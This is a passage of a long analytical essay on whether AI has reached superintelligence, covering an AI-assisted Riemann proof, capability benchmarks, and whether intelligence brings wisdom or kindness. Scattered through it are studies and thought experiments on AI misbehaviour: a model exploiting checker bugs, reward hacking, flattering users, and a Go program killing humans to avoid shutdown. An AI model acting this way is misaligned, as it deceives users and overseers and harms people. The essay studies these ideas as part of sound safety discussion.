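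The human contribution matters because the definitions are about what a mind can do by itself. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the proof seems to have required its human guide's expertise, unlike other recent AI results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI had released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

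Volunteers checked Alpöge's code within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they established:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The code proves that exact statement, with no altered definitions.
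4. Several independently written checkers accept the proof.

Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains why he wrote one of them. AI models had become very good at finding bugs in Lean's core, and some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. He had not seen any AI agent try this unless someone asked it to.

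Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check with the same outcome. He also checked a shorter version that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic made with Claude five days after the announcement, and it passed too. The shorter version has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length.

A Lean check covers only the Lean code. In September, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Torres, a later paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof released with that solution did not match the written one. Alpöge avoided this problem by releasing no written proof, but that left people without a readable proof to learn from.

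Alpöge's written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has used several AI models to draft a 265-page guide, but it reduces the central step to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them and put this one last. People have had two weeks with it, far too short a time to conclude that any of it is beyond human understanding.

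### How large is the lead in mathematics?

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in arguably the most difficult mental endeavour. AI does seem to have overtaken individual mathematicians at solving well-defined problems, since none of them has a comparable record for a single year.

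The age of a problem doesn't measure the size of AI's lead, though. The unit distance problem stood for 80 years, but its solution joined two fields that few people had thought to connect, and a human expert in both who doubted the conjecture might have found it. The Riemann hypothesis is harder to dismiss as a neglected problem that happened to suit AI. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that it was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a solution in about 2035.

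Beating large groups is a stricter test. Genewein and colleagues imagine a group of experts putting about 300,000 person-years into a single problem. Even if 500 mathematicians had worked on nothing but the Riemann hypothesis in every year since 1859, they would have put in only about 83,500 person-years, mostly without coordination. So we can't conclude from mathematicians' failure to prove it that the larger group would also have failed.

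Mathematicians also choose questions, invent concepts and explain why results are true, and the evidence that AI leads in these tasks is much weaker. The short Lean proof suggests that models can help tidy up their own work, but mathematicians still do much of the explaining. On 1 December, hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear a colleague discuss the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

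### Persuasion, proteins and robots

A mind with a *jagged ability profile* is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. A large lead in mathematics would not make such a mind superintelligent under most definitions, which require it to outperform humans at almost all tasks.

Bostrom's 1998 definition explicitly included social skills, and AI is already strong in one of them, persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These comparisons with skilled people are more informative than a comparison with the average adult. But persuasion is only part of social skill, and someone who is excellent at raising money can be poor at settling a quarrel or running a team.

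The results in biology are harder to judge. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes using general-purpose models to design proteins that attach to chosen targets. Specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). That may be a useful rate. If each design independently had an 11% chance, a laboratory that tested 20 would have about a 90% chance of at least one success. To tell whether the models are above human level, we would need to know how well human experts do on the same targets with the same tools.

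Robot control looks like a weakness. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave language models a simulated humanoid and ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. The fairest comparison would be with a person steering the same robot, rather than one using their own body, which they have practised with all their life. Definitions also differ on whether robot control should count. Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their levels, and Good asked only about intellectual activities. Planning a sequence of movements is at least partly intellectual, but robot control alone would be a weak basis for denying that AI is superintelligent.

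AI research, the field on which Good's argument depends, is a more serious gap. People still supervise it, and even the AI Futures Project doesn't think AI can replace the best human researchers yet.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

It would be convenient to replace this patchwork with one number. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, merges the results of many benchmarks into a single scale. It works rather like Elo ratings, with benchmarks in place of opponents. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

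1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(C − D)</sup>)

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a more capable model should score higher. Epoch looks for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results. This lets it compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks, provided that results from other models link those benchmarks.

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 in November 2026, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169, according to *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. Six days later, Epoch reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the new record. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point gain equals about four months of progress.

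The index doesn't measure how far above humans a model is, because its scale contains only models. At launch, Epoch set the scale by fixing the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with Elo ratings, the zero is arbitrary, so a model at 174 is not 16% more capable than one at 150.

Epoch could put people on the scale by giving them the same benchmarks, but it would have to decide which people. An ordinary adult would do badly on tests written for specialists, while an imaginary team that sent its best member to each one would do far better than any real person. Depending on that choice, a model could be far ahead of "humans" or behind them. A single number also can't show uneven abilities, since a model that is brilliant at mathematics and poor at planning could have the same index as one that is fairly good at both.

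### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a pattern in the jaggedness of AI's abilities, a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Writing a proof is a verifiable task, while planning a hospital's reform is open-ended because people may disagree about the plan's quality even after trying it.

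There is good reason to expect such a gap, because developers improve models by letting them attempt a task many times and reinforcing the attempts that succeed, which is much easier when a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. The Riemann proof fits this pattern. Claude's contribution passed every formal check, while a readable explanation, for which no such check exists, lagged behind.

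Other evidence fits this pattern less well. AI beats experts at persuasion, which has no answer key, although some results, such as donations, can be counted. The best language model failed 39% of the time on robot tasks, even though a simulator can presumably be used to check whether the robot has finished. Protein binding can be verified too, but only through slow, expensive laboratory work. Quick, inexpensive checking is probably very helpful but neither necessary nor sufficient, and how much developers have trained a model on a kind of task must also matter.

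Claude's results on Anthropic's test of research judgement suggest that open-ended abilities are also improving. That doesn't refute Kapoor and colleagues, because a gap can widen while both kinds of ability improve. But showing that it is widening would require measuring both in the same units, and open-ended work is inherently hard to score. There is therefore better evidence that the gap exists than that it is growing.

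AI could have large effects even if the gap lasts. Yudkowsky worries about the Riemann proof because the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can test definitively, including improving AI.

### Verdicts

In the verdicts below, a "system" means a model with its usual software tools, and work that depended on an expert's guidance does not count.

| Definition | Verdict | Main reason |
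|---|---|---|
| AGI, measured against the median adult | Met | Models match or exceed the median adult at most cognitive work done on a computer |
| Sanders and Casar: banned | Met, on a plain reading | A system need only match humans across a broad range of domains |
| Hawley and Blumenthal: superintelligence | Met in part | Ability is probably sufficient, but a plausible escape from human control is harder to establish |
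| Amodei: powerful AI | Met in part | Clear in mathematics, unproven in biology and several other fields |
| Yudkowsky: transhuman | Met in part | Substantially above humans in some fields, but the definition gives no range |
| Chalmers: AI+ | Met in part | Above every human on some measures, with no agreed measure of general intelligence |
| Chalmers: AI++ | Not met | No evidence of a general lead as large as that of humans over mice |
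| Morris and colleagues: top level | Not met | Superhuman at some tasks, but not across the range |
| Good: ultraintelligent | Not met | The best people still do better at some intellectual activities, including parts of AI research |
| Bostrom, 1998 and 2014: superintelligent | Not met | The large leads cover too few fields |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Not met | Models do not significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks |
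| Genewein and colleagues: ASI | Not met | No reliable lead over large expert groups across virtually all tasks |

The verdict on the Sanders and Casar bill is the most open to dispute, because their summary doesn't specify which humans a system has to match. If matching ordinary adults is enough, the bill would ban products already on sale. If a system has to match the best specialist in every domain, current models probably fall short.

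## Does more intelligence bring more wisdom?

Bostrom's first definition of superintelligence included "general wisdom". His 2014 definition refers only to cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Good judgment could count as one of those domains, but the definition no longer mentions wisdom. A machine that outperformed every scientist and strategist but made reckless decisions would not meet the first definition, though it might meet the second.

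Removing wisdom from the definition has an advantage, though, because we can then ask whether a machine that meets the rest of the definition would also be wise. If a superintelligence had to be wise by definition, "a superintelligence would be wise" would be true, but we would learn nothing from it about the machines engineers will build.

*Wisdom* here means good judgment about what matters and what to do, including awareness of the limits of one's own knowledge.

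### Tests of wisdom

Psychologists hardly studied wisdom before the 1980s. In 1990, Paul Baltes and colleagues in Berlin introduced the first formal test, which treated wisdom as expertise in how to live. Participants hear a short problem, such as a 15-year-old girl wanting to get married right away, and think aloud about what one could consider and do (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2023, *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research*). Trained raters then score the answer for knowledge of life, knowledge of strategies for dealing with it, attention to context, tolerance of different values, and handling of uncertainty. Someone who simply says that 15 is too young would score low. A participant who scores higher might agree that it usually is, then ask whether the girl is seriously ill or lives in a society where early marriage is normal.

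Robert Sternberg's 1998 *balance theory* focuses more on what people use their abilities for. In this theory, wise people use them for the common good, so a brilliant and far-sighted tyrant would not be wise. Wise people balance their own interests against those of other people and society, and the short term against the long term.

Igor Grossmann measures *wise reasoning* by asking participants to read about a conflict between groups or individuals and predict how it will develop. Raters check whether the participant considers other people's perspectives, expects change, sees more than one possible outcome, admits the limits of their knowledge, and looks for compromise and a resolution. *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership* (Grossmann and Brienza, 2018) gives the example of a woman who wrote to an advice columnist because her husband kept showing political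 clips to their guests. An intelligent but self-centred person might list every time he had done it, which would probably start a fight. A wise reasoner would consider that she may not know his motives, that the habit may pass, and that the guests have their own views.

A high score on a wisdom test doesn't guarantee good judgment. Grossmann's raters reward the search for compromise, but advising a fraud victim to compromise with the fraudster would be bad advice. On questionnaires that ask people to rate their own wisdom, foolish people may lack the insight to give themselves low scores. Dong and colleagues report that scores on different wisdom measures usually correlate at only 0.2 to 0.4 (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one), which is low for tests that are supposed to measure the same thing.

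### Are intelligent people wiser?

Dong and colleagues combined the results of 17 samples in which researchers had measured both wisdom and intelligence.

| Measure of wisdom | Correlation with intelligence | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All measures | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.17 |
| Questionnaires about oneself | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |
| All performance tests | 0.15 | 0.09 to 0.21 |
| Berlin test | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.28 |
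| Grossmann's test | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.11 |

If both traits follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.12 means that about 41% of people with an IQ of 130 are less wise than average, compared with 50% if there were no correlation. Even the Berlin correlation implies about 32%, and part of that correlation may come from the scoring, since raters give credit for knowledge. Wisdom was more closely related to vocabulary and general knowledge (0.21) than to speed and abstract reasoning (0.07). Openness to new ideas (0.29) predicted wisdom better than intelligence did.

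The psychologist Keith Stanovich has long argued that intelligence tests also miss much of *rationality*, which he defines as holding beliefs that fit the evidence and acting in ways that serve one's goals. The tests measure how well people reason when someone tells them to. Rationality also depends on whether they notice that a question needs careful thought, and whether they look for evidence against their own view. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports that several classic errors are largely unrelated to intelligence among university students when each student sees only one version of a problem. One is the framing effect, in which people judge an operation with 90% survival more favourably than one with 10% mortality. Students who see both versions can notice that they are equivalent, but in everyday life people usually see only one.

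*Myside bias* is the tendency to judge evidence in favour of what one already believes. Stanovich and colleagues conclude in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* that its size has very little relation to intelligence. In an earlier study, Stanovich and Richard West asked more than 1,400 students to rate factual claims that their personal circumstances might bias them about. For example, smokers and non-smokers rated claims about second-hand smoke. The more able students showed almost as much bias as the rest.

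Ability might even make the bias worse. In 2013 Dan Kahan and colleagues showed 1,111 American adults a table of figures that was easy to misread. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better. When the same figures were about a ban on carrying handguns, the most numerate people were the most divided along party lines, apparently because they used their skill mainly when the obvious reading went against their side. Attempts to repeat this result have had mixed success, so the safer conclusion is that intelligence gives little protection against myside bias.

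Wisdom might also improve people's lives in ways that intelligence doesn't. In *A route to well-being* (2013), Grossmann and colleagues gave his test to a random sample of about 240 adults from one county in Michigan. Those who reasoned more wisely reported greater life satisfaction, less negative emotion, better relationships and less brooding. These links were modest, with standardised coefficients of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, but they remained after adjusting for social background, verbal ability and several personality traits. Intelligence was unrelated to well-being. The wiser participants were also more likely to be alive five years later, though presumably few people in such a small sample had died.

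Later work makes this result look weaker. In the studies that Dong and colleagues combined, scores on Grossmann's test had a correlation of −0.01 with happiness and life satisfaction (confidence interval −0.16 to 0.14). Self-reported wisdom had a correlation of 0.33, but people who feel good about their lives may also describe themselves as wise.

Better evidence that wisdom and intelligence are separate comes from experiments in which people's reasoning became wiser while their intelligence presumably stayed the same. The University of Michigan's *Cultivating wisdom* (2011) describes work by Ethan Kross and Grossmann on psychological distance. In one experiment, people with strong political views considered what would happen if the candidate they opposed won the 2008 presidential election. Those who imagined this from the perspective of an Icelandic citizen were humbler about their predictions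 than those who imagined it as Americans. Wisdom also varies within a person. King Solomon was famous for wise rulings but ran his private life badly, and Grossmann and Brienza report that a person's wisdom varies from day to day at least as much as average wisdom varies between people.

### How far can we extend the human results?

Correlations like these can be too low for two reasons. Unreliable tests blur any relationship between the things they measure. The usual correction is

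r<sub>true</sub> = r<sub>observed</sub> / √(a × b)

where a and b are the reliabilities of the two tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other reason is restricted range. If a study includes few people of low intelligence, differences in intelligence have less opportunity to show an effect.

Suppose that the wisdom test has a reliability of 0.7 and the intelligence test 0.9. Correcting for this raises the Berlin correlation from 0.22 to 0.28. If the participants' IQs also have a standard deviation of 10 instead of the population's 15, the standard correction for that raises it to about 0.40. Even then, roughly one in five people with an IQ of 130 would be less wise than average. So measurement problems could hide a moderate relationship among humans, but probably not a strong one.

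These corrections can't reliably be extended to minds far above the human range, because they assume that the relationship keeps the same shape outside the group that was tested, and there is good reason to doubt this. No chimpanzee could answer the question about the 15-year-old, so intelligence clearly matters for wisdom over a wide enough range. A mind may need a certain amount of intelligence to be wise and gain little wisdom from more. Or another large increase might bring kinds of foresight that no human has, just as the step from chimpanzees to humans brought new kinds.

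The causes may also differ. Intelligent people may know more about life partly because they read more or stay longer in education. An AI acquires its abilities in other ways, and developers could improve its mathematical ability without adding to its knowledge about life. The human results show that a high test score doesn't guarantee wisdom, but we can't infer from them how intelligence and wisdom would be related in a transhuman mind.

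### The case that wisdom comes along

On one view, wisdom is just intelligence applied to hard questions. Overconfidence, for example, makes it harder to achieve goals. Suppose a mind takes 20 risks, any of which could ruin its plans, and believes each is 99% safe. If it is right, it has an 82% chance of getting through all of them. If each is only 90% safe, the chance is 12%. A mind will keep failing if it misjudges the limits of its knowledge, ignores the long term or can't see how other people will react. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of situations, then a very intelligent mind must already avoid most of these mistakes.

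I think this argument is right about intelligence in that broad sense. Stanovich's findings don't count against it, because they concern intelligence tests. A person with a high IQ and poor judgment has less of the broader ability than the score suggests, and the same may be true of an AI with excellent results in mathematics.

But the argument covers only judgment about how to reach a goal. Wisdom also includes judgment about which goals are worth having, and Sternberg's theory includes concern for the common good in its definition. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence alone would not produce that concern.

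Glück and Weststrate (2022), in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, propose that in humans, the effect of knowledge and reflection on wise behaviour depends on openness, concern for others and control of one's emotions. A doctor who knows how to break bad news may still do it badly when angry or indifferent. If they are right, giving more knowledge to a mind that lacked these qualities would do little to make it wiser. A machine that doesn't feel anger has no need to control it, but it would still need something that served the same function as concern for others.

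### Questions that give no feedback

A more practical doubt is whether a smarter mind could get the feedback it needs to become wiser. A chess program gets a clear result at the end of every game. Someone who advises a couple to stay together may have to wait ten years to see how things turn out, and will never see what would have happened if they had separated. A digital mind could do better than a human counsellor by running a million copies of itself, giving randomly chosen couples different advice, and comparing the results. But it would still have to wait ten years, and more data wouldn't settle whether it should count a lasting marriage, happier adults or happier children as a good result.

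Whether greater intelligence helps depends on what makes a question hard. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) describes wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that ordinary analysis can't solve, and lists seven things that can make a problem unsolvable that way. The examples and verdicts in the table are inferences and don't come from the paper.

| What makes the problem hard | Example | Would more intelligence help? |
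|---|---|---|
| The best answer takes too much calculation | A national railway timetable | Yes |
| It is far outside past experience | A wholly new disease | Probably, if the mind generalises better |
| The underlying process keeps changing | A financial market | Yes, if the mind learns fast enough |
| Nobody can list the possible outcomes | The effects of a new technology | Partly |
| Tiny differences grow into large ones | The weather next month | Only a little |
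| The values at stake have no common scale | A patient's comfort against alertness | Sometimes |
| The choice will change what the chooser wants | Having a child | Not obviously |

In weather forecasting, the benefit can run out quickly. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only about 20 days. A smarter doctor might find a drug that relieves the patient's pain without causing drowsiness, so nobody has to choose between comfort and alertness. If no such drug exists, being smarter doesn't reveal how much alertness a given amount of comfort is worth.

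Wisdom can be learned despite the lack of feedback, since humans face the same problem and some become wise. An AI can also learn from the huge record of advice, law, history and fiction that humans have left. Matching the wisest people therefore looks easier than surpassing them. AI's lead is clearest on tasks whose answers are easy to check, which is rarely true of questions that call for wisdom.

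### Minds that lose interest

In *The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (MIT Technology Review, 2009), MIT neuroscientist Ed Boyden questioned the assumption, made in arguments for an intelligence explosion, that each mind will want to build a better one. He pointed out that a very advanced intelligence with the wrong motivation might notice that the sun will burn out in a few billion years, decide that inventing a smarter machine is pointless, and play video games instead. It might also see too many possibilities to choose between, or become addicted to something that imitated the satisfaction of reaching its goal.

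Suppose that each generation of minds has 90% as much drive to improve the next as the generation before it had. After ten generations 35% of the original drive remains, and after 20 only 12%. The drive approaches zero, where improvement stops. Zero is a *fixed point* of this process, meaning a value that the process leaves unchanged. Boyden concluded that designers would need to build in "motivation amplification", so that drive kept up with intelligence.

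The video-game story is the least convincing part. The death of the sun is a reason to give up only for a mind that cares about permanence, and a mind that wanted better machines for their own sake would have no reason to stop. Addiction is a more serious possibility, because any system that learns from a signal of success may find a way to get the signal without succeeding. Competition would limit the damage. If one company's AI lost interest in research, the company would retrain it or customers would go elsewhere. Boyden's fixed point is a greater threat to a single, unsupervised line of minds, or to a whole society that comes to prefer entertainment.

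Boyden wanted engineers to help answer the old philosophical question of what to do, given all the possible paths. Answering that question is most of what wisdom is for, and a mind could stay fully motivated without being able to answer it.

### Practising against one's own errors

In 2001 Yudkowsky suggested training good judgment through what he called *wisdom tournaments*, in which an AI would simulate versions of itself with deliberate faults, such as false beliefs, reduced intelligence or distorted reasoning. It would then look for habits of thought that led even these versions to the right decision. For example, a version that wrongly believed its programmers were lying might still act well if it had a firm habit of checking with other people before doing anything drastic.

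This partly solves the feedback problem. The AI knows which fault it introduced, so it can check whether the simulated version overcame it. It can also practise thousands of times without hurting anyone, whereas people mostly have to learn from real mistakes.

Wisdom tournaments have two weaknesses. An AI can prepare only for faults that it or its designers think of, or for similar ones. It also needs a standard for the right decision, which would presumably come from the AI in its normal state. If the normal version is mistaken about what matters, the faulty versions will learn the same mistake. The tournaments could therefore make a mind's judgment more robust without improving its goals.

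### Building and testing wise machines

Johnson and colleagues, a group that includes Grossmann and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, think AI mainly lacks *metacognition*, the ability to monitor and manage one's own thinking. In their account, a wise person has many rules of thumb and stories for dealing with problems and knows when to use each. One of their examples is a leading cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because the colleague knows the patient's history better. "Trust your judgment" and "trust people who know more" are both sensible rules, so the cardiologist has to find out what she doesn't know, choose between the rules, and check that the result makes sense.

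Ordinary training rewards good outputs, so a model can please a human judge for the wrong reasons. One proposal is to train a model first to recognise which strategy a situation calls for, such as admitting ignorance, and then to carry it out well. Another is to train its explanations together with its answers.

They also suggest that developers aim for wise strategies instead of trying to give AI the "right" values, since people disagree about values and present ones may be mistaken. For instance, an AI might lean towards doing nothing when any of several conflicting human norms would count an action as harmful. But inaction can be harmful too, as when a doctor withholds treatment, so the AI would need good judgment about when to override the rule. That judgment would itself depend on values, because the AI would have to decide which harms are worse.

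Johnson and colleagues doubt that wiser machines would pose the same danger as smarter ones, because people with wise metacognition tend to care more about the common good. This is weak evidence about AI, since some wisdom tests give credit for seeking compromise, and the scoring may explain part of the link. A machine could also learn to recognise its ignorance and anticipate objections, then use both skills for a bad purpose. Johnson and colleagues list possible malicious use among their open questions.

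One proposal for testing a machine's wisdom is to give it new, detailed versions of the dilemmas psychologists use with people. Some would be dilemmas an AI agent might face itself, such as whether to carry out an ethically doubtful request. Human raters would score both the reasoning and the decision. Other models could do the scoring instead if their scores agreed with the humans'.

Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column written by a philosopher. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. That is impressive for a model now well behind the best, but the study measured only how wise the advice seemed to readers.

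Advice can seem wise without being good. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, those who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted them more. Training a model on such ratings would teach it to reinforce users' myside bias, and a more capable model would probably learn to do so more skilfully.

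Expert raters should be harder to flatter, but they can recognise only as much wisdom as they can follow. A computer could check a proof Claude produced that nobody had fully understood, but the wisest people would have no such check on a transhuman mind's advice if they thought it foolish. They could try the advice where little was at stake and wait to see what happened. Johnson and colleagues likewise want AI to enter the world slowly, because people can't fully judge its wisdom in advance.

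## Does more intelligence bring more kindness?

*Kindness* here means caring about the welfare of others for its own sake and acting accordingly. A shopkeeper who is honest only because cheating would lose customers is prudent, and might cheat if nobody could find out. A mind far more capable than humans might often be able to cheat without being found out, so it matters whether intelligence would make it kind or only prudent.

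### Any goal at any level of intelligence

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes the best-known case against expecting more intelligence to bring more kindness. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. That skill would be as useful to a mind that only wanted to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as to one that wanted to cure malaria.

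Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis draws support from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. Someone who believes a building is on fire will leave only if they also want to avoid getting burned. On this view, a machine could know every moral truth and not act on it because it had no desire to be good. Even if Hume was wrong and some moral beliefs do motivate, the thesis could still hold, because a strong enough desire for something else might override those beliefs, or a mind might become extremely intelligent without acquiring them.

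An intelligent machine would also have a reason to keep its original goal. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) imagines a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The machine considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, but it can only compare the two by how many paperclips each would produce. Changing its goal would normally lead to fewer paperclips, so it doesn't change.

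There are strange exceptions. Suppose a stronger machine threatens to smash the paperclip maker and every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the paperclip maker rewrites its goal. The paperclip maker might accept because that would leave more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) uses cases that depend on the machine's environment to argue against a strong version of the thesis, but not a weaker one.

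### From possible to likely

Under the orthogonality thesis, an intelligent and callous mind is possible, but that doesn't mean people are likely to build one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that discussions of AI risk often slide from the first claim to the second. Bostrom points out that the thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal, whether bizarre or benevolent.

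How likely a mind is to be callous depends on how it is made. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that knowledge and values evolved together in living things because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive, so evolved intelligence always comes with values. This is a good reason to doubt that evolution would produce a brilliant mind devoted to counting sand, but a weaker reason to expect kindness. A leopard has values too, but they don't include concern for the antelopes it hunts.

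The philosopher Peter Railton has proposed that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. On this view, a system that became highly intelligent would acquire moral abilities by default, and removing them might damage its other abilities. The philosopher Leonard Dung replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that a system can have moral abilities without having moral goals. For example, a machine might write the best ethics papers in the world without being motivated to follow their advice.

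Dung thinks current AI methods give some support to the orthogonality thesis. *Reinforcement learning*, in which developers reward a system's successful attempts, works with a huge variety of rewards, including pointless ones. Some game-playing programs have learned to move in circles endlessly because that earned points. But it is still unclear whether such varied rewards could produce a mind that is good at nearly everything. If only training that draws heavily on human life can do that, the range of likely goals would be much narrower than the range of possible ones.

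### Could reason supply the motive?

Immanuel Kant thought that reason alone could move people to act morally. Suppose someone borrows money by promising to repay it, but intends to break the promise. If everybody did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the trick would stop working. The borrower's plan depends on other people following a rule that the borrower ignores, and Kant thought that no rational principle could justify this exception. On his view, dishonesty is a failure of reason, and a perfect reasoner would be perfectly moral.

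Chalmers wrote that if intelligence goes with rationality and rationality goes with morality, an intelligence explosion should bring a morality explosion. He leaned towards Hume's view but was not certain.

However, a policy can look selfish without making a special exception for anyone. The paperclip maker could think that everyone, itself included, should do whatever leads to the most paperclips. Under this terrible rule, it might have to break its promises while humans keep theirs.

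A Kantian could reply that a mind with such a rule is not fully rational. Bostrom can accept this, because his thesis is about intelligence in a narrower sense. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. That preference may well be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning. An article published by Oxford University Press (2015) makes the related point that even if reason leads all agents with conscious plans and values to the same conclusions, a machine might be extremely effective without being that kind of agent.

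Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, humans and AI have a decent chance of agreeing on them. An AI that was a genuine moral agent would then follow the true morality even if its designers wanted something else. AI is already very good at finding mathematical truths, which makes the comparison attractive. But learning that the Riemann hypothesis is true wouldn't make anybody want anything, so the argument also needs to explain why an AI that knew moral truths would want to act on them.

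Häggström lists three things that would all have to be true for intelligence to guarantee morality:

1. Objective moral truths exist.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
3. Any such agent that knows them will act on them.

The third condition is a strong form of *moral internalism*, the view that sincerely judging an act to be right involves some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the real figure is probably lower.

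Even internalism may not help. If a professor lectures superbly on why cruelty is wrong but is cruel without a qualm, strict internalists would say that the professor isn't sincerely judging cruelty to be wrong and is only using the words. They would say the same about a machine that called killing wrong and then killed everyone. As Dung argues, this affects only how we describe the machine and gives us no reason to think it would behave any better. A realist who wants reassurance needs the causal claim that understanding why suffering is bad would produce a desire to prevent it in any mind.

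A perfectly moral mind might also be dangerous to humans. In his 2014 book, Bostrom considers the possibility that pleasure is the only thing that matters. If so, a superintelligence that knew this and acted on it might turn all available matter, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. He suggests a compromise in which humans keep the Milky Way and the other hundred billion or so galaxies are used to produce pleasure, but a mind that cared only about total pleasure would have no reason to accept it.

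### General or merely instrumental intelligence?

The standard argument that AI could destroy humanity combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) argues that both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

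In the claim about superintelligence, they argue, "intelligence" means *general intelligence*, which is human intelligence and more of it, including the ability to ask whether a task is worth doing. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may decide that winning isn't the point. In the orthogonality thesis, "intelligence" means *instrumental intelligence*, which is only skill at reaching a given goal. A machine with general intelligence could reconsider a terrible goal, so the orthogonality thesis would not hold for it. A machine with only instrumental intelligence would be like today's chess programs, which are superhuman at chess but know nothing beyond the board and so can't take over the world.

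Müller and Cannon illustrate the dilemma with an imaginary, vastly improved Go program. To be dangerous, it has to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it must never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. They ask why a program that can reason about so much besides Go would never reach that conclusion.

Häggström answers that the program need not stop pursuing Go. It can consider the idea that other things matter more and reject it. Intelligence includes avoiding false beliefs, and if "matters more" means "matters more to this program", the idea is false. If it means "matters more by the standard of human happiness", the program can agree and keep pursuing Go, because it doesn't care about human happiness. On this account, instrumental intelligence can be as broad as we like, covering power supplies,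 human psychology and moral philosophy, and still serve only the goal of playing Go.

This seems to refute the claim that the two premises are inconsistent. It is less convincing as a prediction, because humans do sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act on the new ones. They may do so partly because they have many goals and know them only vaguely. A banker who becomes a teacher, for example, may have discovered that being useful, which they already cared about, mattered more to them than money.

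Häggström admits that his defence is partly circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal. The Go program has one by assumption. A mind whose goals came from training on millions of varied examples might be more like the banker, with several half-formed, conflicting aims. Such a mind could change a great deal on reflection, but the result would depend on which aims it started with.

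### Cooperation that pays

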